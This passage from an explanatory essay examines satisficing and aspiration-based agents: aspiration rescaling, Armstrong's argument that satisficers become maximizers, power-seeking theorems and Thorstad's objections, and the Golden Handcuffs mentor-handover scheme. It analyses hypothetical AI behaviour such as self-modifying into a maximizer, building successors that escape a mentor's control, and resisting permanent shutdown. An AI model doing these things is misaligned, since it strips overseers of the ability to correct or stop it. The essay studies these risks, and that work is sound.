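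Dumas therefore tried giving the agent a target for its total reward, which it has to update as it goes. The obvious method is to subtract whatever the agent has already received. Suppose the household in the earlier example wants its robot butler to bring home 18 apples on average. Half the time, a market stall is open, and the butler has to take a crate of 30 and go home. The other half, the stall is closed, and the butler goes to a shop that sells up to 24 single apples. It has no apples yet, so subtraction leaves its target at 18. But if it buys 18, the average is 24, because it cannot return the extra apples from the crate. To average 18, it has to buy only 6.

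A second method, aspiration rescaling, gets this right. The lowest average the butler can achieve is 15 and the highest is 27, so a target of 18 is a quarter of the way up. At the shop, a quarter of the way from 0 to 24 is 6. But the butler needs to know the range accurately, whereas a maximizer needs to know only that buying an apple scores higher than not buying one. If the butler thought the shop had only 12 apples, it would put the highest possible average at 21 and the target halfway up. If it then bought half of the 24 apples it found there, its average would be 21 instead of 18.

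### Low estimates and overshooting

Early in training, Dumas's agents underestimated how much reward they could get, so they treated even a modest target as hard to reach. The rescaling agent began each episode by maximizing reward, whatever its target, and overshot. Later in training, it tried to compensate by avoiding reward near the end of each episode.

The help desk shows the effect in its simplest form. Suppose the agent has an aspiration of 0.70, and its estimates are half the true values:

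| Procedure | True average | Early estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The ranking is correct, so a maximizer would choose D, as it would with perfect estimates. The aspiring agent should use mostly C. But every estimate is below 0.70, and D's is the closest, so the agent uses only D, the exploit, until D's estimate rises. Once that estimate reaches 0.98, the agent mixes D with C, which it still underrates, and sends about 55% of requests to D. It stops using D only as it learns more about C.

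At the help desk, each request corrects the estimate directly. In a task with many steps, the estimate for one action depends on estimates for later ones, and the agent's behavior depends on all of them. Dumas found that the rescaling agent could get stuck in a poor strategy as it stopped exploring. Subtracting the reward already received gave steadier results, because an agent that overshot could sometimes recover by collecting no more reward.

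A later version took its range of possible values from two other agents, trained separately at different settings. After 100,000 steps, these agents had settled on their final behavior in the boat and bandit tasks, but their estimates were still too low. Rescaling matched the subtraction method only after a million steps. So the agents learned which actions were better well before their estimates of the actions' values became accurate. A designer who wants a learning agent to reach a target rather than maximize may have to allow for a period in which it maximizes anyway.

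Dima and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already has a correct model. When there is one quantity to control, their algorithm calculates what two fixed reference policies would achieve from each state, one above the target and one below. After every step, it moves the target to a corresponding position between the two values for the new state. This resembles Dumas's rescaling, but because the values are exact, the agent meets its target on average from the first run.

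Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's guarantee requires that SAT-RL be able to return to every state, whereas Dima and colleagues' guarantee assumes a finite environment in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. Any task with a time limit meets this second condition if the state includes the time. The condition also allows for permanent harm, which the agent can foresee and avoid if its designer has included that harm among the quantities to control. The assumption that is harder to meet is that the agent has a correct model of its environment. An agent that had to learn the model by trial would face Dumas's problem again, and might do permanent harm while learning.

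### Turning into a maximizer

One of Dumas's reasons for choosing aspirations was an argument in Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong considers a satisficer, an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth one unit and the level is 9, the agent is content when it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. If it is below that level and can rewrite its own program, it may turn itself into a maximizer of the same utility, because a maximizer would achieve at least as much on average and the rewrite may be simpler than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers can ban every version of this rewrite.

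In one reader's example, Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore has to become a maximizer to meet her target.

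Another reader replied that Sally need not rewrite herself if she chooses a whole strategy before the toss, because she could plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this as further support, since a satisficer that plans ahead would already act like a maximizer. But 9 is the highest expected result that any strategy in the game can produce, so only a maximizing strategy can meet a target of 9. With a target of 8.5, accepting the 9 would be good enough, and she would not need to change. The example therefore shows what happens when a threshold is set at the maximum, much as only D met the help desk's threshold of 0.90.

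Readers also asked why a satisficer that already meets its threshold would become a maximizer. Armstrong answered that becoming one would also meet the threshold, so the satisficer has no reason to refuse. The outcome then depends on the rule for choosing among acceptable plans. A learner that takes the first acceptable plan it draws from a trusted distribution would rarely choose to modify itself, for the same reason that it would rarely delegate to a maximizer.

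Two other replies change the agent's goal. In the first, the agent counts at most 9 paperclips in each possible outcome when it calculates the expected number. It would refuse a tiny chance of an enormous number of paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer might accept. But Armstrong classes this agent as a maximizer with bounded utility, and it may keep recounting its paperclips, like Bostrom's agent. In the second reply, the agent aims for a range, such as 8 to 11 expected paperclips. It would then have a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, since a maximizer would overshoot the range. SatisfIA's aspirations work in the same way.

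Even a satisficer that cannot edit its own code might build a maximizing helper. One commenter worried that such helpers would keep running after the satisficer had reached its goal. A target range rules out a helper that produces too much, but still allows one that produces the right amount by harmful means.

These replies weaken Armstrong's claim that satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous. His argument still shows that a threshold on the result does not limit how the agent reaches it. Bandit theory can't determine how dangerous satisficers are, because its algorithms choose from a fixed list of options.

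### Whether satisficers seek power

A related argument applies even if the agent never changes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that many ways of making decisions, including satisficing, tend to favor actions that keep more outcomes available. Their satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold.

In one of their examples, three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0, and the threshold is 3. Suppose one outcome is that the agent shuts down, and the others, X and Y, are possible only if it keeps running. There are six ways to assign the values:

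| Shutdown | X | Y | Maximizer keeps running | Satisficer keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Never | 50% of the time |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Never | 50% of the time |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Always | 50% of the time |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Always | 50% of the time |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Always | Always |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Always | Always |

Both agents keep running two-thirds of the time on average across the six rows. If an agent's choice depends only on the values, swapping the values of two outcomes also swaps its chances of choosing them. The agent therefore chooses each outcome equally often across all the assignments, and two of the three outcomes require it to keep running. An agent that minimized value would have the same average. If 99 of 100 outcomes required the agent to keep running, the average would be 99%.

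The result depends on that symmetry. A rule that favors what human staff usually do is not symmetric, and neither is one that applies safety criteria to the available plans, as Heitzig recommends. The result also requires that the agent be able to choose among outcomes. An agent that picks individual actions at random may never reach X or Y, even if it keeps running.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about a particular agent from an average over all possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines an earlier theorem by Turner and others about agents that maximize. Several of Thorstad's objections apply equally to satisficers, because the theorems for maximizers and satisficers both count rearrangements of a goal.

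Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. The maximizer in the first row of the table shuts down, and the other rows don't change that. They would matter if training were equally likely to produce any of the six sets of values, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Another objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. With 98 such states in place of shutdown, the agent in the table would keep working on X or Y only 2% of the time on average. If the counting argument is right, designers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior, which also weakens the original argument.

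Thorstad also argues that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even remove options, by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

These are strong objections to treating the theorem as a forecast of catastrophe. But they don't show that a threshold removes the incentive to avoid shutdown, and for many tasks it clearly doesn't. Suppose the help-desk agent uses C, and every request that arrives while it is switched off scores 0. It could be off for one request in six and still average 0.60, since 0.72 × 5/6 = 0.60. A maximizer would have a reason to prevent any interruption, while the satisficer could accept short ones. But permanent shutdown would make both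 miss their goals, so both would have a reason to resist it.

### A threshold for handing over control

A threshold can also determine when an agent hands over control. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) maximizes expected reward most of the time, but when its prospects look poor, it gives control to a trusted mentor, which can be a person or another AI system. Cohen also worked on Mentee, which relied on a mentor to explore safely.

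The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number. After long experience of ordinary rewards, it becomes confident that familiar situations are safe, but it cannot be as confident about new ones. At every step it predicts the average future reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the prediction is −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor, even if everything would otherwise go perfectly, because 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1.

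The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that it can learn strategies it would not have tried. On step t it does this with probability t^(−1/3), which gradually falls toward zero.

The first theorem limits how often the agent's expected future reward is at least ε worse than that of its best mentor. For any small ε, the expected number of such steps in a run of T steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so their share of the run shrinks toward zero. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a ceiling on the expected number of steps on which the prediction falls to −1 or below. Like the ceilings on satisficing regret, it does not grow with the length of the run, but it can be high. If L is 999, rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, the ceiling is about 7 million steps.

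The safety theorem covers events that a short computer program can recognize, such as the first time anyone erases the customer database. If L is large enough relative to the length of that program, the maximizing part of the agent never causes the event unless a mentor has caused it before. The agent considers every environment that a computer could simulate, including one that behaves normally until somebody erases the database and then gives −L forever. If the event has never happened, nothing in the agent's experience rules this environment out. The agent gives such an environment more weight when the event is simpler to describe.

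This guarantee, unlike those for bandits, holds whatever reward the forbidden event would bring. Even if erasing the database raised the measured score to 1, the agent would leave that action to a mentor.

However, each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the required L. A 30-bit description needs an L of more than a billion. The bound behind the performance theorem contains the term 6(L + 1)² T^(2/3). Even with L = 999, this term is larger than the trivial limit, T, until the run exceeds 10²⁰ steps. A real agent might learn much faster than the bound suggests, but Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested one. Their ideal version cannot be computed, and they say experiments will have to show whether a practical version can be both safe and useful.

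The protection also depends on the mentors. If the help-desk staff act as mentors and use D for one request in a thousand, they will eventually disable somebody's reply form. The safety theorem doesn't rule out an event that has happened often enough before, and D's high score gives the agent a reason to adopt it. If the mentors never use D, the agent won't either, but it will also avoid a harmless new procedure that works better than anything the staff do. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, and that this may keep it from performing better than people.

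They also raise a version of the problem that Armstrong's readers discussed, in which the agent might create a successor without the handcuffs. The safety theorem would prevent this if a short program could recognize such a successor, but telling one apart from ordinary software might take a long program. If the agent did create one, a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
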